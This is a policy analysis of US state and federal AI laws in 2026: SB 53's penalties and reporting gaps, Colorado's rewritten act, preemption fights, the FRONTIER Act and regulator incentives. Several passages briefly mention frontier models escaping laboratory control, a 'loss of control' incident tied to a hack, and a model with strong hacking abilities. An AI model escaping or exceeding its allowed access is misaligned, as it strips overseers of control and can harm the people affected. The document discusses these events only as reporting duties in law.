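The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports another suspicion, from the journalist Pranav Dixit, that OpenAI could advertise how powerful its unreleased models were and then take credit for slowing them down. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which sponsored SB 53, found OpenAI's claim to support the law "a little funny" given how it had behaved in 2025. But he welcomed its request to toughen the law, because many policymakers are still surprised that a model can be dangerous before its release.

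None of these accounts rules out that the hack alarmed OpenAI's managers. But OpenAI risked little by making the request when it did. California's legislative session ended on 31 August, and a bill must be in print for 72 hours before its final vote, so legislators had about a week to draft and negotiate an amendment. They don't appear to have passed one. On 9 September, Newsom's office was still defending SB 53 as it stood. OpenAI hadn't said whether it would monitor models during training if the law stayed the same.

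### When breaking the law pays

The economist Gary Becker provided the standard model of deterrence in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). Suppose that a company gains g from breaking a rule, that the probability of a sanction is p and that the penalty is F. If the company cares only about money, and is neither especially afraid of risk nor attracted to it, it will break the rule when

g > p × F.

The right-hand side is the expected penalty. SB 53 caps F at $1 million per violation. If a company thinks it has a 10% chance of being caught and fined, the expected penalty is at most $100,000.

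Press reports in August 2026 put OpenAI's revenue at a rate of about $40 billion a year, which is

$40 billion ÷ 365 ≈ $110 million a day.

If reporting an incident would delay a new model by one day, and the model would add 1% to revenue, hiding the incident would bring in an extra $1.1 million. That is more than the maximum fine, so the company would still profit from hiding the incident even if it were certain to be caught. Revenue overstates the gain, because running a model costs money, but an investigation could easily delay a release by more than a day.

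The concessions in SB 53 also compound each other. An audit raises the chance that someone discovers a breach, and a higher cap raises the possible penalty. Suppose that yearly audits would have increased the chance of a sanction from 10% to 30%. With the earlier cap of $10 million, the expected penalty would have been 0.3 × $10 million = $3 million. Without the audits and with the cap at $1 million, it is 0.1 × $1 million = $100,000, one-thirtieth as much.

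Losing the audits may have mattered more than the lower cap. In *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed the evidence on ordinary crime and concluded that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. Companies may respond differently, since they can employ lawyers to estimate both the chance of being caught and the likely penalty.

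The maximum penalties in other laws vary enormously. The figures for SB 1047 assume a training run that cost $1 billion in computing.

| Law | Maximum penalty | Equivalent time at $40 billion a year | Expected penalty at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million | 13 minutes | $100,000 |
| RAISE Act, final version, later violation | $3 million | 39 minutes | $300,000 |
| RAISE Act as first passed, first violation | $10 million | 2 hours | $1 million |
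| SB 1047, first violation that causes harm | $100 million | 22 hours | $10 million |
| EU AI Act, 3% of turnover | $1.2 billion | 11 days | $120 million |

On these figures, a one-in-a-thousand chance of the maximum European fine would cost OpenAI more on average than a certain chance of California's maximum. However, the EU fine is based on the previous year's turnover, so for a company growing this quickly it would be well below $1.2 billion. A regulator may also hesitate to impose a huge fine on a company its government wants to attract, which makes a fine less likely. Even so, the European fine is so much larger that Europe could enforce its law very rarely and still have the stronger financial deterrent.

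### What the calculation leaves out

A court order that stopped a developer from using or selling a model for a week could cost it many times SB 53's maximum fine in lost revenue. SB 1047 expressly allowed injunctions, and the European Commission can restrict a model's access to the market. SB 53 lists only civil penalties for breaches of its safety duties, so the attorney general would have to seek an injunction under other laws.

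The number of violations could also matter more than the cap on the fine for each one, and SB 53 doesn't explain how to count them. A report that was 100 days late could cost a company up to $100 million if a court treated each day as a separate violation, but no more than $1 million if it counted the whole delay once. Even then, hiding one incident could breach several duties, for example if the company also made a misleading statement and ignored its own framework.

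Reputational damage may deter companies more than legal penalties do, but that depends on who is harmed. In *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (2008), Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin estimated that American companies caught misstating their accounts lost over seven times as much through damage to their reputations as through legal penalties. But in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (2005), Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly found that polluting companies' stock market losses were about the size of their legal penalties, which left little sign of separate damage to reputation.

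Investors and customers have good reason to avoid a company that cheats them, but less reason to avoid one that harms strangers. A frontier AI accident could be either kind of case. A business that gives an AI agent access to its own systems will care whether the developer hides break-ins, but someone using a chatbot to plan a holiday may not.

Victims can also sue. Neither California bill gave them a new right to do so, but SB 53 doesn't change existing rights, so a hacked company can still claim damages under ordinary law once it finds out who hacked it. It might not learn this even if an incident report is properly filed, because reports under SB 53 are exempt from the state's public records law.

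Becker's model also treats a company as a single calculating person. The managers who decide whether to report don't pay the fine themselves, but they could lose their jobs over a cover-up, and many people simply obey the law. SB 1047 would have strengthened managers' personal motive to comply by requiring the chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to sign a yearly statement of compliance, which SB 53 does not require.

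### The case for modest laws

The best argument for SB 53 is that it became law, while SB 1047 was vetoed. A bill that would do five times as much good as a weaker one is worth no more if it is only a fifth as likely to pass.

SB 53 also turned voluntary promises into legal duties, which Senator Scott Wiener's office described as creating a level playing field. Before 2026, a company could quietly stop following its published safety plan. A large developer in California must now follow its plan or publish and justify any change. It must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. Officials may therefore learn about dangerous models before anyone outside the company can use them.

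Brookings presents the law as a first stage, in which structured transparency builds the evidence for later regulation. This is a reasonable approach to a technology that legislators don't understand well, but it depends on officials receiving the right evidence. The Office of Emergency Services will summarize reported incidents every year from January 2027. Developers had no clear duty to report any of the break-ins that became public in 2026, so the first summary could leave out the most informative events of the year. The public can also submit reports, but the office doesn't have to review them.

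It is harder to judge whether legislators will tighten the law. A spokesperson for Newsom told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated". The text only partly supports this, because the yearly review of definitions covers who has to comply but not what counts as a critical safety incident. Legislators can also ignore the review's recommendations. An earlier draft let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer by regulation, but that power wouldn't have closed the reporting gap.

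Newsom called California's law a blueprint when he signed it, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and other states have since used it in opposite ways. Illinois built on it by adding audits, while Hochul used it as a reason to weaken a stricter bill that New York's legislature had already passed. A modest law can therefore make the next one easier to pass but limit how strict it is.

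Wiener and Newsom are leaving state office. Their successors could close most of the reporting gap by deleting the words "causing death or bodily injury" from the clause on loss of control. Developers would object, with some justification, that they would then have to report every trivial escape in a laboratory. A new sponsor would probably have to negotiate a threshold between a harmless test failure and a death, starting from OpenAI's August request.

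## How US state laws are delayed, rewritten or overridden

A legislature can't stop a later one from repealing its laws, so supporters of a state AI law have to keep defending it. The companies it covers have a stronger reason to stay interested than those supporters do, because the law will cost them money every year.

In *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989), the political scientist Terry Moe argued that American politicians know they will hold power only for a while, so they try to protect their policies from their successors by writing detailed duties and deadlines into law, even if this makes the agency clumsier. Their opponents usually have enough votes to influence the design too, and they would prefer an agency that doesn't work. One of his cases was the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which Congress created in 1972. In 1981, with Ronald Reagan in the White House, Congress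 told the commission to rely on industry's voluntary standards wherever those were adequate.

In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), Eric Patashnik examined why some reforms last by comparing several federal laws that had passed despite organised opposition. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 removed many special tax breaks, but Congress restored a lot of them over the next two decades. Congress deregulated airlines in 1978, and that reform survived. Congress abolished the agency that had set fares, and airlines invested in routes that only made sense in a competitive market, so few of them wanted the old system back. Patashnik concluded that a reform is safer once people have built businesses and careers around it.

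On this view, an AI law is most vulnerable between its signing and its effective date, when hardly anyone has gained from it and companies can still avoid the cost of compliance by getting it changed. Changing it should become harder later. Auditors in Illinois, for example, will have a business to defend from 2028, and a developer that has already paid for compliance has less reason to spare its competitors the same expense.

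### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado passed the first broad state AI law, Senate Bill 24-205, in 2024 and replaced it two years later, before it took effect. The law dealt with discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care, and wasn't about frontier models.

Robert Rodriguez, the Democratic leader in Colorado's Senate, worked with a Connecticut senator to have both states adopt matching AI laws. Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, then threatened to veto his state's bill. Colorado Governor Jared Polis's administration wanted a task force instead of a law, according to The Sum & Substance's *"With reservations," Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* (2024), but Rodriguez went ahead alone. His bill passed the House by 41 votes to 22 and the Senate by 28 to 7.

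Governor Polis, who had founded internet companies before entering politics, signed SB24-205 on 17 May 2024 "with reservations". He criticised its "complex compliance regime" and asked for improvements before it took effect in February 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) thought his statement "sounded more like a veto". Business groups told Polis in a joint letter dated a week after the signing that they shared his concerns and that the bill left most of their own unaddressed (AFSA, *SB24-205, Industry Concerns*, 2024). They had almost 21 months from the signing to get the law changed, with the governor's encouragement.

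Colorado legislators tried to amend the state's AI consumer protection law in 2025 and failed. KUNC's *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law* (2026) reports that five other prominent Democrats pressed them to delay it. One was Attorney General Phil Weiser, who would have had to enforce the law. His office had testified in 2024 that the bill had too few guardrails. Weiser and Senator Michael Bennet, another of the five, were running for governor.

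In an August 2025 special session, Colorado legislators moved the start date of the state's AI law to 30 June 2026. They still couldn't agree on what to change, according to Mondaq's *Colorado AI Law In Flux* (2026). A delay was an easier compromise because it gave opponents more time and let supporters say they had kept the law.

Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April 2026, and its complaint quoted the doubts of Polis and the other five Democrats. It made four constitutional arguments, according to Baker Botts' *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (2026):

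- The law violated free speech by forcing xAI to change what its chatbot, Grok, said on contested subjects.
- It regulated work in other states, although xAI had no office in Colorado.
- Its key terms were too vague.
- It violated equal protection by exempting discrimination intended to increase diversity.

The Justice Department joined the suit on 24 April, relying on equal protection. A federal civil rights law gives the department an automatic right to join an equal protection case if the attorney general certifies that it is important to the public, and the judge admitted the department the same day, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* (2026). The department would need a different argument against California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act, which don't deal with discrimination.

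On the day the Justice Department joined the case, Weiser agreed to suspend it and not to enforce the law for the time being. A magistrate judge approved the arrangement on 27 April without deciding whether the law was constitutional.

Legislators introduced a replacement, SB 26-189, on 1 May. The Senate passed it 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), and Polis signed it on 14 May. Rodriguez sponsored this bill too. The signed act, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), also lists Manny Rutinel as a sponsor, although he had helped write the law it replaced.

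| | 2024 act | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Tell people when an automated tool materially influences a decision about them |
| Prevention | Risk management programmes and yearly impact assessments | Developers document a tool's uses, training data and limits |
| Reports to the attorney general | Within 90 days of discovering discrimination | None |
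| After a refusal | Notice and an appeal | An explanation within 30 days, correction of wrong data, and human review where commercially reasonable |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after 60 days to fix the problem (until 2030) |

Someone who is refused a mortgage keeps useful rights under Colorado's new law. But one applicant can rarely tell whether a system treats a whole group unfairly, and the new law drops the assessments and reports that could have revealed it. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) adds that the state also dropped a legal defence for companies that followed a recognised risk framework and fixed the problems they found. Colorado therefore removed both the duty to test for discrimination and an incentive to do it.

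The lawsuit probably didn't start the rewrite, because a working group that Polis had set up published its proposal on 17 March, three weeks before xAI sued. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) names industry pressure and the suit as causes. Supporters of the first law may also have preferred a modest law to another delay or a defeat in court. Senate President James Coleman, a co-sponsor, said the new bill was "reasonable for businesses to comply with" (Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado's Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026)).

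The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027, more than two and a half years after Polis signed the original. The attorney general may have to wait longer to enforce it, because the April court order also covers any replacement law. The order gives xAI 28 days after the state adopts its final rules to ask for an injunction, and the attorney general can't pursue violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on that request.

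If the rules become final on 1 January, xAI files on 29 January and the judge takes three months, the attorney general could pursue only violations that occur after 13 May. That date would be later if the state adopted its rules later. In October, business groups asked Weiser to revisit his proposed rules, partly because they thought the implementation period was too short, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

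### When states defend their laws

xAI has done worse against states that fought back. In March 2026, a federal court refused to block a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. The judge found that xAI relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports.

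Minnesota banned AI tools that create fake nude images of real people, with 197 legislators in favour and one against. xAI sued almost three months later, days before the ban took effect. In September, the court refused to suspend the law, partly because it reasoned that a company that feared irreparable harm would have sued sooner, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (*Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban*, 2026).

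These laws are easier to defend than Colorado's was, because one requires only a summary and the other bans something very few people support. Both rulings are also preliminary. Still, a lawsuit helps a company much more when the state's own leaders already want to change the law.

### The federal attempts

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides, or "preempts", a conflicting state law. Congress can preempt state law by statute, and agencies can sometimes do so by regulation if Congress has given them the power. A president can't do so merely by giving orders to federal officials. Most of the Trump administration's measures against state AI laws therefore have little direct legal force.

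| Date | Measure | Legal force | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, in a budget bill | Would have bound the states | The Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| Late 2025 | A ban in the annual defence bill | Would have bound the states | Congress left it out |
| 11 December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | Binds federal agencies, not states | The Justice Department joined xAI's suit |
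| 12 February 2026 | Letter opposing Utah's HB 286 | None | The bill died |
| 20 March 2026 | Legislative framework | None without an act of Congress | No law so far |
| 1 July 2026 | Federal Trade Commission's proposed policy statement | The agency's opinion, which doesn't bind courts | Still a proposal in late November |

The 99–1 vote makes the moratorium look less popular than it was. Even Senator Ted Cruz, its main advocate in the Senate, voted to remove it after a compromise with Senator Marsha Blackburn collapsed. Opponents included state attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*.

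Republican leaders tried again four months later with the annual defence bill. An unpopular provision is harder to vote down when it is attached to a bill that Congress passes every year. Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025) reports that Donald Trump asked for the ban himself, complaining of "overregulation by the States".

After that failed, he signed Executive Order 14365, which created a Justice Department task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. The order also denied states with "onerous" AI laws any money from a $42 billion federal broadband programme that wasn't for building networks. A state that lost money could sue, arguing that only Congress can attach such a condition. But a governor who needs the money this year may prefer weakening an AI law to waiting for a court.

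The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices deceptive business practices. Broadband Breakfast reports that the agency's proposed statement treats a law like Colorado's original act as "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with federal regulation. The statement relies on an idea in Trump's order that a state law can force a company to deceive people by requiring its AI model to alter truthful answers. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. Even if a court accepted the theory, it would be hard to apply to SB 53, which doesn't regulate the content of models' answers.

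### Utah's HB 286

The letter to Utah had no legal force, but it is the federal measure with the clearest apparent success. Utah's HB 286, written by Doug Fiefia, who once worked in sales at Google, would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. Companies whose chatbots had a million monthly users and were likely to attract children would also have needed a child-protection plan.

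The letter went to the Republican majority leader of the Utah Senate. Keith reports that Fiefia withdrew the bill. A state party leader has good reasons to avoid a quarrel with a president of his own party. The same letter might have increased support for a Democratic leader in California or New York.

Four months after the letter, Fiefia beat a sitting senator in the primary, 69.5% to 30.5%. Voters had many other things to consider, so the result doesn't prove that they liked the bill, but defying the White House on AI clearly didn't stop him from winning. He was also one of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states who signed a letter in June opposing a federal freeze on state AI laws. They feared that companies would use the freeze in court to attack many other state measures.

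Republican legislators have electoral as well as constitutional reasons to object to federal preemption of state AI laws. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites an Annenberg survey in which 53% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. State legislators of either party also lose power when Congress overrides their laws.

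### The administration's reasons

The March framework calls AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. This argument is reasonable because a developer normally trains one model for the whole country, so a California rule about training affects people in Texas who can't vote for California's legislature.

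Trump also argues that 50 sets of rules would let China overtake the United States. The argument is more convincing against some laws than others, since a ban on releasing dangerous models would slow a company far more than having to publish its safety plan.

The administration also has to keep its coalition together. Technology investors want lighter rules, and some finance Leading the Future. Opponents of diversity programmes disliked the Colorado act for other reasons. When the Justice Department joined the lawsuit, one of its officials said such laws make companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology" (Justice Department (2026)).

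Social conservatives and parents' groups helped defeat the moratorium. The March framework would leave general child-protection laws in place, perhaps partly to win them over.

Officials became more worried about AI in the spring of 2026. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates the change to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. In early June, Trump established voluntary government reviews of new frontier models.

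On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on "super intelligence". The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee on safety, according to the Associated Press. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but NDTV Profit reported that it was voluntary and legally unenforceable.

The accord doesn't override any state law, although companies may cite it to argue that state laws are unnecessary. State law could make some of the accord's promises enforceable. If a company copied the promise to hire an external auditor into its safety framework under SB 53 and then didn't hire one, California's attorney general could seek a penalty.

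### One rulebook or fifty

The technology industry's main complaint about state AI laws is that they form a patchwork. Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, told a Washington panel on 1 December that states might define AI products differently and impose conflicting duties. Some online safety laws, for example, require companies to check users' ages while limiting the personal data they can use for the check. He argued that small businesses would suffer most, and that some might withdraw from states with difficult rules.

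The argument also has Democratic supporters. Scott Peters, a California congressman, praised "clear, uniform transparency, and safety standards" in a statement that Rep. Jay Obernolte's office published in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*.

Fiefia replied on the panel that states had acted because Congress hadn't, and that federal lawmakers could learn from what the states tried. He objected to even a temporary freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI". But he thought the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, which are much of what a frontier safety law is meant to address. Alan Butler of EPIC wanted Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them.

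The patchwork argument is fairly weak against the three frontier laws. Their heaviest duties fall on a handful of companies, which can afford lawyers, and New York largely copied California's definitions. A developer that reported every covered incident within 72 hours would meet the ordinary deadline in all three states, though it would have to file with several offices. The argument is stronger against laws like Colorado's, which reached ordinary employers and lenders, and it will grow stronger against frontier laws if more states write their own.

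Delaying a national standard makes it harder to achieve. Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a think tank, observed in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) that preemption gets harder as states pass more laws. This fits Patashnik's account, since each law that takes effect gives more officials, auditors and advocacy groups something to defend.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most serious attempt at a national standard grew out of a June 2026 draft bill by Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, which would have frozen state rules on how companies develop AI models. Bullock called it the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought its preemption clause made it harmful overall.

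The two sponsors divided the draft into 11 bills because a single bill could have gone to as many as eight committees, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). They put the safety rules in the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, and introduced it on 23 July with two more sponsors from each party.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is stricter than California's law in several ways. It requires yearly audits and lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. It also counts any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, even if no one is killed or injured, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face hack.

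In exchange, Section 9 bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers regarding outside audits, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. The June draft's freeze would have ended after three years unless Congress renewed it, but Section 9 has no end date.

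That version would have made much of the system depend on the Commerce Department. An official appointed by the commerce secretary would write the rules and license organisations to assess the largest developers. The official could raise the coverage thresholds but not lower them, and states couldn't fill the resulting gaps with new duties of their own. The bill does let state attorneys general opt in to enforce its audit and reporting duties, so a reluctant administration couldn't block all enforcement.

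On 19 November, just over two weeks after the Democrats won control of Congress, Trahan published an outline that would replace this clause with "floor preemption", which would override only state laws that protect people less than the federal law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that she had been under pressure over preemption since June, when Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements in her home state urging her to oppose a ban on state AI laws. The election probably mattered because it gave her an alternative to compromising with Obernolte. Under a Republican majority she had needed a Republican partner to get the bill out of committee, but from January Democrats will chair the committees.

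Under a federal floor, it can be difficult to decide whether a state law is more protective than the federal one. Suppose federal law required reports of all escapes within 15 days, while a state required reports within 72 hours but only if somebody was hurt. The state law would have a stricter deadline but a narrower scope. The federal health privacy law HIPAA has a similar clause, and lawyers handle it by comparing individual provisions instead of whole laws.

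The floor also removes much of what the industry hoped to get from the bill. Under the July version, developers would have accepted federal audits in return for relief from state rules on the same subjects. With a floor, they would face both the audits and any stricter state laws. The new version would therefore do more for safety if it passed, but companies have more reason to fight it, and Republican votes will be harder to win.

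H.R. 9925 is unlikely to go any further. In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December. Lau and colleagues report that by 1 December he still hadn't accepted Trahan's rewrite, and she was considering going ahead without him. Bills that haven't passed expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so she would have to introduce the new version in the next one. Neither Fiefia nor Butler expected a comprehensive federal AI law within a year. If they are right, American enforcement in 2027 will depend mostly on officials in California, New York and Illinois.

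## Why appointed regulators act or hold back

Lawmakers often leave the details of a safety rule to an appointed official. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have let someone chosen by the commerce secretary write the audit rules. New York has given its rule-making power to the Department of Financial Services, whose head the governor nominates. These officials never face voters, but they answer to people who can promote them, fire them or cut their budgets, and they have reputations to protect.

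### Who a regulator answers to

Economists describe a regulator as an "agent" working for several "principals". A federal agency in the United States usually has at least three. The president chooses its head, congressional committees write its laws and approve its budget, and courts can overturn its decisions. None of them can watch the agency closely, and the agency generally knows more about its subject than they do.

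In *Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control* (1987), Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast argued that politicians can control such an agent more easily through procedure than through punishment. Politicians can appoint sympathetic people, cut the budget or remove the agency's head, but punishing an agency after it has disobeyed takes time and political effort. If an agency has to announce a proposed rule, accept comments and justify its decision, the groups that got the law passed can object before the rule is final. Congress can also choose who has to prove what. A drug company must prove to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a drug is safe before selling it, whereas California's attorney general must prove that a developer broke its own safety framework.

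In *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control?* (1983), Weingast and Mark Moran tested how well Congress controls an agency by studying the FTC, which many people in the 1970s thought was ignoring Congress. They found that the agency's choice of cases closely followed the views of the senators on its oversight subcommittee. After several activist senators left the subcommittee, the agency lost their protection, and in 1980 Congress stopped its plan to restrict television advertising to children.

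An agency has more freedom when the president and Congress disagree. Suppose that the strictness of AI enforcement runs from 0 to 10, that the president wants 2 and that the majority in Congress wants 7. If the agency chooses 5, the president will veto any bill that raises it and Congress won't pass one that lowers it. The same is true of any level between 2 and 7. *Who Controls the Bureaucracy?* (Hammond and Knott, 1996) shows this more generally. The United States will be in roughly this position from January 2027. But the president has more influence than the example suggests, because he can usually replace an agency's head without new legislation.

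In 2026, the administration repeatedly exercised this kind of control over the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests frontier models. In April, the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that officials had realised he used to work for Anthropic. His successor resigned after three months. In June, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. By November, CAISI officials had been told to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials who spoke anonymously for Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Critics fear that the White House will soften CAISI's findings to please the industry,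 while others think that closeness to the president could bring it more money and attention.

CAISI can't order a company to do anything, and the government doesn't have to follow its advice. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested a new Anthropic model days before the government blocked it with export controls, but that the decision came out of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. The administration was evidently willing to stop a frontier model, but it did not leave the decision to its technical experts.

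### Staff and money

CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A House bill would double that. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million, but he withdrew an amendment for that amount because nobody could yet say what the agency would need.

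Britain's AI Security Institute does similar work to CAISI but has a much larger budget. The Associated Press puts it at about eight times CAISI's, and Transformer puts it at almost six times. Transformer also reports that the institute has more than three times as many staff. The table compares these budgets with OpenAI's revenue of about $40 billion a year.

| | Yearly budget | Time OpenAI needs to take in as much |
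|---|---|---|
| CAISI, fiscal 2026 | $10 million | 2.2 hours |
| CAISI under the House bill | $20 million | 4.4 hours |
| UK AI Security Institute | About $60–80 million | 13–18 hours |
| Obernolte's estimate of CAISI's needs | $100 million | 22 hours |

Revenue is a crude comparison, since a lab spends much of it on serving customers, but CAISI does compete with the labs for the same few specialists. If each specialist costs the government $250,000 a year, $10 million pays for 40 of them, with nothing left for computing. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told Congress that these specialists could easily earn more in the private sector, and suggested recruiting them for short "tours of duty". Such stints might fill the posts, but many of the people testing a company's models would then expect to work for that company or a competitor soon afterwards.

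OpenAI has also asked for more funding for CAISI. It may value the tests, and a company that wants one federal rulebook has an interest in a credible federal tester.

Little public data exists on the size of the state bodies' AI staff. California's Office of Emergency Services mainly deals with wildfires, earthquakes and floods, and New York is building its office from scratch. Some of their work needs few people. If ten developers have to send California a summary of their internal risk assessments every three months, the state gets 40 documents a year, which one or two analysts could read. Checking whether the summaries are accurate would take a testing laboratory.

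### Patrols and alarms

In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz described two ways for politicians to supervise an agency. In "police patrol" oversight, they inspect a sample of its work themselves, looking for mistakes. In "fire alarm" oversight, they give citizens and organised groups ways to find out what the agency is doing and to complain, and then deal with the complaints. McCubbins and Schwartz thought Congress sensibly preferred fire alarms, because legislators spend no time on agencies that have upset nobody and get credit for helping the people who complain.

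"Fire alarm" oversight, which relies on outsiders to complain, works less well for AI safety because there may be no outsider who knows enough to complain about a near miss inside a laboratory. CAISI's published assessments gave outsiders information they could react to. The assessments stopped in June, and Congress did not start asking why until August.

Companies can complain too, and they find out immediately when an agency demands their documents. A legislator who relies on complaints will therefore hear much more about enforcement that went too far than about enforcement that never happened. Audits and government testing are closer to police patrols and don't have this bias, but they need funding every year.

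### Mistakes that people can see

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter argued in *Reputation and Power* (2010) that the FDA owes much of its power to its reputation and works hard to protect that reputation. If the agency approves a drug that kills people, people can identify the victims and the official who signed the approval. If it takes an extra year to approve a drug that would have saved lives, the people who die in the meantime rarely know that the drug could have helped them. An official who wants to avoid blame therefore has a reason to delay.

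The new AI laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union don't require approval before release, so this incentive mostly runs the other way. Let q be the chance that a product causes a disaster, b the chance that the public then blames the regulator, R the damage to the regulator's reputation and C the criticism it would get for intervening. A regulator that cares only about its reputation intervenes when

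q × b × R > C.

Suppose that q is 2%, R is 100 and C is 1. If the product needed the regulator's approval, the public would almost certainly blame the regulator for a disaster, so b is 1 and the left-hand side is 0.02 × 1 × 100 = 2. This is more than C, so the regulator intervenes. If the company released the product without asking anyone, b might be only 0.3, and the left-hand side would be 0.02 × 0.3 × 100 = 0.6. This is less than C, so the regulator leaves an equally dangerous product alone. C is probably also higher in the second case, because the regulator has to start a public fight with a company whose product people are already using.

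In American courts, a company can challenge a fine, but the public usually can't challenge an agency's decision not to enforce a law. The Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that judges should normally presume they can't review such decisions.

Reporting duties slightly weaken the incentive to hold back, because a regulator is much easier to blame for a later disaster if its own files contain a warning. A cautious official might respond by acting on the warning, or by interpreting the duty so narrowly that borderline reports never arrive.

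Pressure groups can also change which mistakes the public notices. In *Groups, the Media, Agency Waiting Costs, and FDA Drug Approval* (2002), Carpenter found that the FDA approved drugs faster when the disease had wealthier patient organisations and more news coverage. AI safety groups could similarly draw attention to a regulator that does nothing, although the people they would speak for haven't been hurt yet.

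The federal government came closer to an approval system in 2026, when it delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6, as Transformer reports. An official who has approved a model can't later say that the company alone decided to release it. If such approvals become routine, federal officials may start to behave more like drug reviewers, and the usual complaint will be that they are too slow.

### How companies influence regulators

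An agency may also hold back because the companies it regulates have won it over. Stigler argued that regulation usually ends up serving the industry, and later researchers studied how this happens. In early 2024, before any of the American frontier laws existed, Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), asked AI policy experts how the industry was influencing policy in the United States. The experts mentioned influence over which subjects get attention in 15 of 17 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence through academics in 10, management of what policymakers know in 9, and the industry's high status and its influence over the media in 7 each. Political donations and later jobs in the industry were not among the most common answers.

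Most interviewees didn't think the industry had already captured American AI policy. They worried more about weak rules, or none, than about strict rules that protect large companies from small competitors.

The study provides little evidence about enforcement. The interviewees talked mainly about the content of policy, and the only two from government were a current and a former congressional staffer. The sample was small and included nobody then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. The interviewer also showed people a table of possible channels before asking which ones mattered.

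**Material reward.** Bribery is the crudest form, and Wei and colleagues set it aside as less relevant to the United States. An official's investments are harder to dismiss, because the official's decisions can raise their value without anyone offering anything.

**Later employment.** The prospect of a job in the industry may make officials more lenient or stricter. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. But *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), by Ed deHaan and colleagues, found that lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission who later joined private law firms had generally enforced the law more aggressively, though there were signs of the opposite in some cases. A law firm wants to hire someone who wins difficult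 cases. An AI developer hiring a model evaluator might likewise value technical skill, or might prefer someone who never caused it trouble.

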